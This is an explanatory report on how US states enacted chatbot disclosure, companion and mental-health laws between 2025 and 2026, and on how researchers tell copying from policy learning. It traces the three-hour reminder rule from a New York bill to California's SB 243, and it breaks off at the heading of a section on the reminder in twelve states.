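# How chatbot laws spread among US states, and what this shows about policy learning

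## The chatbot laws and how states make them

Chatbot laws in the United States are state statutes on AI systems that people talk to in ordinary language. They cover when a company must disclose that its chatbot is not human, what it must do when a user mentions suicide, and how the chatbot may behave with children. A few of the laws bar chatbots from offering therapy. Congress has not passed a similar law.

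The largest group of these laws deals with companion chatbots, AI systems built to sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations (the wording of the definition varies by state). New York enacted the first in May 2025, California enacted the second that October, and ten more states had followed by the end of August 2026. Republican governors signed the laws in Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, and Democratic governors signed the other eight.

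Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found two duties in all twelve laws. The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users in the state, must tell users that they are talking to an AI. It must also have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help.

A dozen states of differing politics passed much the same chatbot law, most of them before anyone could have measured what such a law does. Only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force when Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, published their comparison on September 1, 2026. The other nine take effect in 2027. By about two months after California's law took effect, at least six more states had moved chatbot bills past a committee or through a full chamber, according to Baker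 Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026).

### Three kinds of law

MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, sorts the statutes into disclosure, companion and mental health laws in *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026).

A disclosure law requires a business to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and does little else. Maine has a typical one. According to the summary in Taft's *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026), it bars anyone from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. The law covers customer-service chatbots on shop websites as well as companion apps.

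Companion laws also require a crisis protocol and, in most states, set extra rules for minors, such as limits on sexual content and emotional manipulation. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply theirs to a broader category, conversational AI services, which includes most systems that simulate human conversation.

Mental health laws cover chatbots that offer therapy or similar care, or that users would reasonably think offer it. Utah permits these chatbots under conditions, while Illinois and Nevada prohibit the use of AI in therapy itself. Tobey and colleagues counted at least eight states with such laws by September 2026: those three plus Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

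A single statute can span several of these categories. Every companion law contains a disclosure rule, and several also forbid chatbots from posing as licensed therapists. Connecticut's companion rules are part of an "Online Safety Act" that also covers hiring software, social media feeds and whistleblowers at AI developers.

### How a bill becomes a state law

A bill needs a sponsor, usually a single legislator, though committees introduced the Idaho and Iowa chatbot bills. A committee then holds a hearing, where companies, advocates and parents may testify, and rewrites the bill or lets it die. If the full chamber approves the bill, the other chamber repeats these steps, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. Both chambers must agree on identical wording before the bill goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it. The letters in a bill's number generally show where it began. HB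 means a house bill and SB or S means a senate bill, with local variants such as Iowa's SF and Nebraska's LB.

The text can change at any of these stages, and it can also move to a different bill. New York passed its 2025 companion chatbot law as part of a budget bill. Washington enacted HB 2225 while a senate bill, SB 5984, stalled; *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the same main provisions for both. A bill that passes both chambers can still fail. In June 2026 Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed HB 2311, a companion chatbot bill with a Republican sponsor that resembled the laws other states were enacting.

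All this happens fast because most legislatures sit for only a few months, starting in January. In the last week of February 2026, chatbot bills passed one chamber in Arizona and Iowa and cleared committees in five states, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The same firm's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only every other year and did not meet in 2026. Their absence from the 2026 wave therefore does not show whether their legislators wanted a companion law.

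State legislators introduce far more chatbot bills than become law. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in March 2026. Democrats had introduced 53 percent and Republicans 46 percent. A later edition of the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted 126 bills in 37 states. By August, governors had signed eleven of the year's bills.

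In March the Future of Privacy Forum stressed how different the bills looked. In June *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) described the enacted laws as "more alike than they are different". These judgments can both be right, because the first covered all the bills introduced and the second only those that had passed (plus Hawaii's bill, then awaiting a signature). Committees, lobbyists and governors may have let through one type of bill and stopped the rest. If so, some of the similarity among the laws would come from this selection, however much the drafters copied.

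Most of the laws take effect some time after they are signed, which gives companies time to change their products. A legislature can therefore copy another state's law before it has taken effect. The delay varies a lot. Nine of the states that passed laws in 2026 set them to take effect in 2027, whereas New York's newest law, signed at the end of October, takes effect about nine weeks after signing.

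Enforcement falls mostly to state attorneys general, who can sue for civil penalties. California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves. An attorney general may also write rules that clarify vague duties, as Colorado's proposed to do in August 2026. States can also act without a chatbot statute. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under general consumer protection laws, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

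### The laws in order

The table below gives the six laws of 2025 that later legislators had before them, then the companion laws of 2026.

| State and bill | Kind | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| New York S 3008C | Companion | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Nevada AB 406 | Mental health | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Maine LD 1727 | Disclosure | June 2025 | September 2025 |
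| Illinois HB 1806 | Mental health | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Companion | October 13, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1263, Connecticut SB 5, Georgia SB 540, Idaho SB 1297, Iowa SF 2417, Nebraska LB 525, Oregon SB 1546, Rhode Island SB 2195, Washington HB 2225 | Companion | First half of 2026 | 2027 |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Companion | Summer 2026 | By September 1, 2026 |
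| California SB 1119 | Companion (minors) | September 10, 2026 | 2027 |
| New York S 9051 | Companion (minors) | October 28, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Twelve states had a companion law as of early December 2026, based on reported enactments. The two bills signed in the autumn did not change that number because California and New York already had such laws. California's SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's S 9051 bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for users under 18, including a chatbot's claims to be a real person. New York's 2026 budget had already required operators to turn off certain built-in companions for minors by default. Justine Gluck of the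 Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the California and New York approaches could become models for other states when legislatures reconvene in 2027.

Several other bills got through at least one chamber. New York's S 9408, on chatbots in toys, had passed both chambers by August 2026, but the governor had not signed it. Michigan's SB 760 had passed only the senate. In mid-October, parents and legislators were still pressing the Michigan house to take up a package of child safety bills that covers chatbots (Dwyer 2026, *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds*).

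Different parties control Pennsylvania's two chambers, and each chamber backed a different bill. The senate had already passed a Republican's bill, SB 1090. On September 28 the house passed a Democrat's bill by 133 votes to 70, with thirty Republicans in favor, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). The top Republican on the house technology committee objected that companies would have to collect more information about everyone, including children, to know who was a child. In October, The Express' *As Pennsylvania’s legislature wraps up its session* (2026) described a long list of bipartisan proposals on course to fail. Bills that do not pass both chambers before the two-year session ends have to start again the next year.

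Published counts of state chatbot laws differ. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (June 2026) counts twelve states for 2026 but names eleven, two of which, New York and California, had passed their laws in 2025. Eichen and Leong, lawyers at ZwillGen, named the same eleven that month and reached twelve by adding Hawaii, whose governor had not yet signed the bill.

Other differences come from what the compilers were trying to list. The law firm Taft catalogs all kinds of AI laws that affect private business, but its August edition leaves out the companion laws of Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon. It also lists two New York bills, SB 3008 and AB 6767, with nearly the same summary, while others count them as one law. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, includes only statutes that Moen could read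 in an official source, so it lists twelve companion laws in eleven states and six mental health laws. The Future of Privacy Forum includes New Hampshire's HB 143 among the chatbot laws of 2025, but none of the counts of companion laws do. A study of how laws spread can therefore give a different result depending on which list it starts from.

### The deaths that drew legislators' attention

Three deaths come up repeatedly in the debates. Juliana Peralta, of Colorado, began talking to chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Chat logs on her phone showed that bots on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters, had started sexual conversations with her. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His parents allege that it groomed him. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide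 in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT.

All three families went to court. Character.AI settled with the first two in January 2026, so no jury has decided whether its chatbots caused the deaths. The Raines' case against OpenAI was still open in September. By then reporters had found at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum had counted 13 in March, but its count was narrower, with most cases concerning minors who had harmed themselves or tried to, so comparing the two numbers is a poor way to measure growth.

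These cases have documented links to state legislation. Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, approached Colorado lawmakers to help design a bill. California's SB 1119 is called Adam's Law. *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul, who spoke of "too many tragic incidents" when she signed New York's law in October. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the 2026 bills closely track plaintiffs' complaints, especially about weak or missing safety features and designs that foster emotional dependence.

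Still, the deaths explain the attention to chatbots better than they explain the wording of the laws. All eleven states on MultiState's June list require a reminder every three hours, for at least some users, that the chatbot is an AI. Nothing about the deaths suggests that interval, so it must have come from somewhere else.

### Four explanations

In political science, policy diffusion means that one government's policy choice changes the likelihood or content of another's. Four explanations of the chatbot laws are worth testing, and different explanations can be true of different clauses in the same statute.

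- Emulation: legislators copied California or New York because of who had acted, without evidence of results.
- Policy learning: legislators changed their bills because of evidence about how a rule had worked elsewhere or earlier.
- Outside drafts: legislators in several states introduced model bills that companies or advocacy groups had written for them, a practice that Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examines on the industry side and of which EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* is an example from a privacy group.
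- Common shock: each state reacted separately to the same deaths and lawsuits, and to the same signals from the federal government, and would have passed a similar law had no other state done so.

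## How researchers tell copying from learning

Each of the four explanations would produce the same result, a cluster of similar laws within a year or two. Shipan and Volden (2008) described the same problem in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, complaining that many earlier studies showed only that governments tend to follow their neighbors, which several processes could explain. They tried to separate four of those processes in the spread of local smoking rules, using data on the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. The rules limited smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes.

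### Four ways for a policy to spread

Learning and emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, are two of the four processes by which policies spread. In their comparison, a child who stays away from the stove after seeing someone get burned is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, define emulation by what officials perceive as appropriate, so a government can also emulate a general norm without following a particular government.

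Under economic competition, a city waits to ban smoking in restaurants until the next town does, because it may otherwise lose diners to that town. Coercion comes from a higher level of government. For example, some states, encouraged by the tobacco industry, barred their cities from writing any smoking rules.

| Mechanism | Who adopts | When | Likely wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Governments with the staff to study results, so larger ones more often | Once results appear, and for years afterwards | Different from the original where the evidence showed a fault |
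| Emulation | Smaller governments that look up to a larger one | Soon after the leader acts, or not at all | Close to the leader's text, faults included |
| Economic competition | Governments whose neighbors have already acted | For as long as the neighbors' policy lasts | Similar in strictness, in any words |
| Coercion | Governments under a higher authority | After the higher government acts | Fitted to the higher government's terms, or no law at all |

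Shipan and Volden did not compare the texts of laws, so the last column is an inference from their definitions.

The smoking data supported all four mechanisms. When the share of a state's population living under a local smoking rule rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt the rule rose by 49 percent. A city was three times as likely to adopt a rule if the nearest bigger city already had it. A state law that barred local rules cut the odds by 94 percent.

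Those figures come from testing each mechanism alone. When Shipan and Volden put all four in one model, the effect of the nearest bigger city fell by more than half, mainly because much of the apparent emulation was learning from other cities in general. Timing also helped separate emulation from learning. When they used adoptions from two years earlier, the emulation effect fell by nearly half and the learning effect by less than a quarter.

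Shipan and Volden's measure of learning counts how many people live under a rule, whether or not the rule works. They argued that wide adoption was a fair sign of success because cities rarely repealed smoking rules and health studies found the rules effective. They conceded that without such evidence it would be hard to say what governments had learned, and that nobody can learn from a policy that no one has tried. This weakness matters for chatbot laws because legislators who voted on a companion chatbot bill in March 2026 had only about four months of experience with New York's law to go on, and about two with California's.

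Legislators did know how the politics had gone in other states. Karch (2024) points out in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* that legislators may adopt a policy because they expect it to help them win reelection. A political success in another state is enough to create that expectation, and they can see that success as soon as a governor signs the bill. Political learning can therefore happen as quickly as emulation and be hard to distinguish from it, but it does not count as policy learning.

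Economic competition and coercion probably matter less for chatbot laws. An operator must follow the law in every state where it has users, so it cannot escape a state's law by moving its offices elsewhere. The federal government can pressure states, but that pressure reaches all of them at once, so it counts as a common shock.

### A model of who adopts, and when

The standard tool is event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a government adopts a policy in a given year if it has not already done so. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, argued for using it to study state laws. The data have one row per state per year. The outcome is 0 in each year without the policy and 1 in the year of adoption. The state then leaves the data because it cannot adopt the same policy twice. The states still in the data in a given year form the risk set.

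In its logistic form the model is

$$P_{it} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bX_{it} + cN_{it})}}$$

where $P_{it}$ is the chance that state $i$ adopts in year $t$, given that it has not adopted before. $X_{it}$ stands for the state's own traits, such as its income or which party controls its legislature, and $N_{it}$ for the choices of earlier adopters, for example the number of neighboring states that already have the law. The researcher estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the data. If $c$ is zero, earlier adopters make no difference. If $c$ is 0.5, each additional one multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which would lift a state from a 10 percent chance to about 15 percent.

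Which mechanism the model tests depends on how $N$ is defined. Shipan and Volden use the share of the population living under a rule as a proxy for learning, and the nearest bigger city's choice as a proxy for emulation. The results can be no more reliable than these proxies.

Berry and Berry used a probit model, which is similar to this formula but has a normal curve instead of a logistic one. They followed 48 states from 1964 to 1986, during which 27 adopted a lottery, so only about 3 percent of the rows were adoptions. For an average state in an election year, the predicted chance of adopting a lottery rose from 1.3 percent when no neighboring state had one to 23.4 percent when six did. In the year after an election, it rose only from 0.1 to 6.5 percent. Neighbors therefore mattered more in election years, when politicians already had a reason to act.

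This is decent evidence that states influenced each other, but the influence may not have been learning. People in a state without a lottery could buy tickets across the border, which gave their own state a financial reason to start one. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007* also found that regional competition played a role, along with state finances, politics and the social acceptance of gambling.

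To test for learning itself, a researcher needs a measure of policy success. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) measured success in the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which states insure poor children. Each row of its data is an ordered pair of states in a given year, so a researcher can test whether the first state moved its policy toward the second's. Between 1998 and 2001, states were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Success had the strongest effect on changes that lowered costs and on changes made by legislatures instead of agencies. A similar test of chatbot laws would need a yearly measure of how well each state's law was working.

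### When a common shock looks like diffusion

States can pass similar laws at the same time because they are reacting to the same event rather than to one another, as people in a crowd all open their umbrellas when it rains. Suppose two states each have a 2 percent chance of passing a chatbot law in an ordinary year and a 20 percent chance in the year after a widely reported death, and that neither pays any attention to the other. The chance that both pass a law in the same year rises a hundredfold, from 0.04 percent in ordinary times to 4 percent after the death, without either state influencing the other. If one legislature is slower, its law comes a few months later and looks like an imitation.

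Neighboring states often resemble each other, so the same internal pressures can lead them to adopt a policy at about the same time. Berry and Berry warned that this can be mistaken for copying, so they included those pressures in their model as traits of each state. Shipan and Volden also gave each year its own baseline, which accounts for anything that affected every city in that year.

Neither remedy helps much with chatbot laws, because ten of the twelve states passed their first companion law in 2026. A separate baseline for that year would control for the common shock, but it would also hide most of any diffusion, since every legislature began the year with the same two companion laws to look at.

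The remaining test compares states that border New York or California with states that do not. In 2026, 44 states could have passed a first companion law, not counting the four whose legislatures did not meet, and ten did. Two of the seven bordering states passed one (Connecticut and Oregon, 29 percent), as did eight of the other 37 (22 percent). If one fewer bordering state had passed a law, the gap would have reversed, so these figures give almost no evidence either way about whether proximity mattered. Distance may also be the wrong measure for a subject that legislators follow in the national news.

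More promising evidence of copying comes from details that a common shock doesn't determine, such as the three-hour interval between reminders or the order in which a law lists its exemptions. A shock can also lead to copying, as when a death puts chatbots on the agenda and a drafter in a hurry borrows another state's text. Researchers therefore need to test the timing of a law separately from its wording.

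### Measuring shared wording

*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) proposed searching for text reuse in Congress, where the few bills that become law often contain language from other bills. *Text as Policy* applied the idea to state legislatures and checked it against three sets of known answers. The details vary between studies, but a simple version of the method has four steps.

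1. Split each bill into overlapping sequences of a few words.
2. Count the sequences that two bills share, and divide by the number of different sequences found in either.
3. Remove boilerplate, the standard legal phrases that turn up in laws of all kinds.
4. Order the matching bills by filing date, since a drafter can only copy what already exists.

Two invented clauses show how the score is calculated. A bill filed in one state on January 12 reads, "An operator shall provide a clear and conspicuous notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human." A bill filed in another state on February 3 reads, "A company shall provide a clear and conspicuous notice every three hours during any conversation with a minor." Each clause has 18 words and therefore 15 four-word sequences. The clauses share a run of ten words, from "shall" to "hours", which contains seven sequences. Together they have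 15 + 15 − 7 = 23 different sequences, so the score is 7/23, or about 0.30.

Four of the seven shared sequences come from "shall provide a clear and conspicuous notice", which is stock language in consumer law. Without them, each clause has 11 sequences, three of them shared, and the score falls to 3/19, or about 0.16. The three remaining shared sequences all include at least the start of "every three hours", which a drafter working alone might well have written differently. Some methods keep the stock phrases but give rarer ones more weight.

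Other tools, such as the DSSG Fellowship's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a project from a data science training program, look for matching passages of any length. Given a bill, LID quickly finds the 100 most similar documents, then lines up the passages that match best, allowing for small changes. According to the DSSG Fellowship, this can find one borrowed page in a 900-page bill, which a comparison of whole documents would probably miss. Its showcase example is a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill that matches a 2012 Louisiana bill almost perfectly, apart from misspellings and small formatting differences.

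A high score is good evidence that two texts have a common origin, but much weaker evidence that one drafter copied the other. The February bill in the example may come from the January bill, or an advocacy group may have sent the same draft to both sponsors in December. The score and the filing dates would be the same in either case.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice on AI that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico had written for schools. Wyoming's document reuses a template from the nonprofit TeachAI word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted the same template. Someone who compared only Utah's text with West Virginia's could easily conclude that one state had copied the other. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI. The documents also cite other states 61 times, but in only eight of those cases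 did the department adopt something specific from the other state.

Researchers can usually determine where two similar bills got their wording if they find a third text, such as an interest group's draft, that resembles both. If each bill shares phrases with the draft that the other bill lacks, the drafters of both probably worked from it. Shared mistakes are also evidence of copying, because two drafters who borrow from the same source may both keep its reference to a subsection that does not exist.

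A low score does not rule out copying, because a legislator can borrow an idea without its wording, and drafting offices often rewrite bills in their own style. Reading each bill and recording what it requires can catch such cases. *AI Watermarking* (2026) did this for 43 laws and bills on labeling AI-made content, 32 of them from 18 states, and sorted them by six features of their rules. The method is slow, and it cannot distinguish a borrowed idea from one that two legislators had independently.

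### What studies of state AI bills found

The main quantitative studies of state AI bills all use data from before the chatbot wave of 2026. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) has the oldest data, which end a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers counted 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, and ran a logistic event history model on the adoptions. Earlier AI laws in neighboring or politically similar states made no measurable difference. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest this may be because legislators did not want to seem indifferent to people's jobs.

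The data are too thin to rule diffusion out. The estimate for neighboring states is 0.86 with a standard error of 0.94, so the data are consistent with a neighbor's law cutting the odds of adoption by more than half or multiplying them almost fifteenfold. The inflation result is also shaky, because the figure is national and the same for every state in a given year. It may reflect anything else that changed from year to year. The study also treats AI laws as one policy, although they ranged from study committees to limits on insurers' algorithms.

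Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025) compared the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity was between bills in the same state, where legislators reintroduced a failed bill in a later session or filed duplicates in the same session. Bills in different states used similar rhetoric, but Kim found only limited reuse of text across states and sessions. A 2026 conference summary, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, also covers more than 600 bills from those years and reports that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. Definitions matter because the definition of a chatbot determines which products a law covers.

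The largest sample is in a report from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, collected 1,804 bills, 1,564 of them from states (including Washington, D.C.) and the rest from Congress, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They compared these with three model bills:

- The Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.
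- A bill that the human resources software company Workday reportedly developed and promoted.
- The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative legislators.

Pham and colleagues compared bills with model bills sentence by sentence, ignoring sentences of fewer than ten words. Two sentences matched if they scored at least 80 percent on a similarity measure based on how many edits would turn one into the other. The researchers called a bill highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences had a match in it.

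| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes 25 matches, about 1.4 percent of the sample. This is a minimum for copying, because the search compared bills with three known templates, not with each other. All the matches with Workday's bill were in states, while five of the twelve matches with the Lawyers' Committee's bill were in Congress. Pham and colleagues think press coverage of Workday's bill, and opposition to it, may partly explain the drop in 2025.

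Two details in these results show how much judgment the method needs. Reporters had named a Connecticut bill, SB 2, as similar to Workday's draft, but it fell short of the ten-sentence threshold, while an Oklahoma bill they had not named reached it. Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee's model, even though the model came out only in December of that year. Some of the shared text may have gone from bills into the model, or both may have used older language. The researchers also analyzed the latest version of each bill, which can be much newer than its filing date.

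*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, examines why some AI bills pass and others do not. It covers 386 bills tracked until October 20, 2025, a week after California's governor signed SB 243. The researchers looked for combinations of six state traits, including income, workforce skills and the governor's party, that were associated with bills passing or failing. Bills on how governments themselves manage AI passed most often (44 of 114). States with a weak business environment or few technically skilled workers tended not to pass AI bills. None of the six traits is about what other states had done, so the results are not evidence for or against diffusion.

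No text-reuse study of the chatbot bills seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The older AI bills show little copying, but they cover such different subjects that there is little reason to expect shared text. About 30 percent of the bills that Pham and colleagues collected set up task forces, and many others deal with deepfakes or schools. Copying is much more likely among the chatbot laws, because twelve states passed them on a single subject within about sixteen months.

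### Evidence that would favor each explanation

Researchers cannot use adoption statistics to decide between the four explanations, because there are too few laws and too little time between them. Documents are more useful, especially bill texts, filing dates, outside groups' drafts and hearing records. Committee reports also help, because they show some of the reasoning that a finished law leaves out. *Regulating AI* (2026) counted 31 states with a committee or similar body on AI, 18 of which had published reports.

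- **Emulation:** The text closely follows California's or New York's, including any mistakes, and no outside draft matches it better. The sponsor filed the bill soon after the leading state acted. In hearings, supporters mention that state's example but no results from its law.
- **Policy learning:** A clause departs from earlier laws at a point where evidence had shown a problem, and the change came after the evidence. A hearing record, committee report or sponsor's memo shows that legislators discussed it. A better-drafted clause is not enough, since a careful lawyer could have improved it without any results to go on.
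- **Outside drafts:** A company's or group's draft is older than all the matching bills, and each bill is closer to the draft than to the other bills. Emails, lobbying records or a sponsor's own account show how the draft reached the legislature.
- **Common shock:** Bills cover the same dangers but differ in their definitions, thresholds and wording. Filing dates bunch after a death, a lawsuit or a federal announcement and not after another state's law. Some sponsors filed before any other state's text was public, and states where the victims lived acted early.

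## Disclosure rules: from a single notice to timed reminders

The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is older than the companion chatbot laws. California's 2018 version was a rule against deceiving customers and voters. By the summer of 2026, eleven states had passed laws requiring operators to repeat the notice every three hours, at least to some users. The spread of the three-hour interval is a good test of whether states copied each other.

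### A single notice, on varying conditions

According to MultiState, Utah, California, Colorado and Maine have enacted or amended general disclosure rules. The four states differ on when a company must make the disclosure.

California's bot law, SB 1001 of 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, according to the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025). A bot here means an automated account designed to pass for a person's. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot escapes liability. Liability depends on intent to deceive, regardless of what a reasonable person would have believed. The law does not cover a chatbot that befriends a teenager without trying to sell anything.

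Utah's SB 149 of 2024 dropped the intent requirement. A business that used generative AI to deal with consumers had to say so if a consumer asked. Members of licensed occupations, such as doctors, had to disclose it at the start without being asked. In 2025 SB 226 narrowed both duties. The consumer's question must now be clear and unambiguous, and licensed professionals must disclose AI use unasked only in high-risk interactions, such as when the AI collects health data and gives advice on important decisions. Neither version has a reasonable-person test. The 2025 law does not require repeated notices, but it shields a business whose chatbot identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation.

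Colorado's SB 205 of 2024 deals mainly with discrimination by AI systems, but one clause covers disclosure. A company that offers an AI system meant to interact with consumers must tell each consumer that they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. In April 2026, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave June 30, 2026, as the effective date of the act's main provisions.

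Maine's LD 1727 has the opposite default and requires a notice only if a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer. If a shop's website has a chat window with no name, photo or label, the shop has to give the notice in Colorado unless it can argue that the window was obviously a chatbot, but in Maine it needs to do so only if someone can argue that customers might be fooled.

None of these laws requires reminders at fixed intervals. One clear notice is enough if the concern is that a customer will mistake software for a salesperson.

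### A New York bill and a California amendment

The earliest known bill with a three-hour interval is New York's *A. 6767* (2025), which Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced on March 13. It would have required a notice at the start of any interaction with an AI companion and at least every three hours after that. The notice had to be spoken or printed in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type, and it had to state that the companion was a computer program, "unable to feel human emotion". The bill had no reasonable-person test. Its title contains a blank, "Part __", the label New York uses for the components of a budget bill, so the text may have begun as a draft for the budget.

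New York passed a milder form of the rule in its budget that May. The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), requires a clear and conspicuous notice, spoken or written, that the user is not communicating with a human. The law kept the three-hour interval but dropped the type-size requirement and the sentence about emotion, and the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. A New Yorker who chats for two hours in the morning and two more in the evening may therefore see only one notice all day. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes the New York notice as including a statement that the AI cannot feel human emotions, which was in Vanel's bill but is not in the law.

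When Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 on January 30, 2025, it required operators to remind users "periodically" that a chatbot was not human. By March 28, fifteen days after Vanel introduced his bill, amendments had replaced that word with a requirement to give notice at the start of any interaction and at least every three hours after that, the same interval as in Vanel's bill (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

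The two bills have nearly identical wording for twenty words at this point. They differ only in the name of the product ("AI companion" in New York, "companion chatbot" in California) and in two connecting words ("for continuing" in New York, "during ongoing" in California). A similarity score based on four-word sequences is only 6/28, or about 0.21, because each substitution breaks up several sequences. The similarity is clearer when the sentences are read side by side.

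California later moved even closer to New York's wording. The enacted text of SB 243, in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires the reminder "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions", which replaces California's own connecting words with New York's.

This is strong evidence that the two texts are related, though no document shows that a California drafter had seen the New York bill. An outside group could have sent the same sentence to both legislatures. The committee analyses of SB 243 from April and July 2025 make that less likely, because they call the bill "author-sponsored", which in California means that its official sponsor was the legislator and not an outside organization. A lobbyist could still have suggested the amendment informally.

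### No recorded reason for three hours

California's committees write an analysis of each bill before a hearing, and any reason for the reminder's interval should appear there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), prepared for the April 8 hearing, explains the reminder as a way to counteract the harms it describes, including addictive use and suicides. It does not explain why the interval is three hours or mention New York's bill. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of July 8 does neither, although New York's law was two months old by then. The Assembly committee's staff did compare the reminder with AB 410, another California bill, but by their account AB 410 required a notice at the start of a conversation and an honest answer to any question about it, which makes it a precedent for the first notice but not for the interval.

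New York's politicians also explained the reminder's purpose but not its interval. Assemblymember Alex Bores said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025) that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts a growing emotional attachment. Governor Hochul's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the rule under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

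Legislators wanted to repeat the notice for the reason Bores gave. A user who was never deceived can still become attached, so a rule against deception does not protect that user. The same issue came up in California, where TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and its allies argued that the 2018 bot law already covered deceptive bots. The Assembly committee's staff replied that the bill was also about "emotional entanglement".

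On that reasoning, three hours looks too long. The Assembly analysis says the average Character.AI user spends around two hours a day on the service. Someone who chatted that long would never reach the first timed reminder, even in a single sitting. Legislators may have cared mostly about the heaviest users, but neither analysis makes that case. TechNet and its allies did not propose a different interval. They called reminders unnecessary for general-purpose AI models and warned that a company could be sued if a glitch kept a notice from appearing on time.

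California did change who gets the reminder. One later version of SB 243, as summarized by the California Legislature, kept the three-hour reminder for all ages, but only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The final version requires only a single notice in that case and limits the timed reminder to users the operator knows are minors. They must get the reminder whether or not a reasonable person would be misled, and it must also suggest taking a break. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test for other users, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice even when they expect most people to know the chatbot is not human.

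When the 2026 sessions opened, legislators in other states could choose between two versions of the reminder rule. New York's version required telling all users that the chatbot was not human, while California's covered users known to be minors and also required a reminder to take a break.

### The reminder in twelve states

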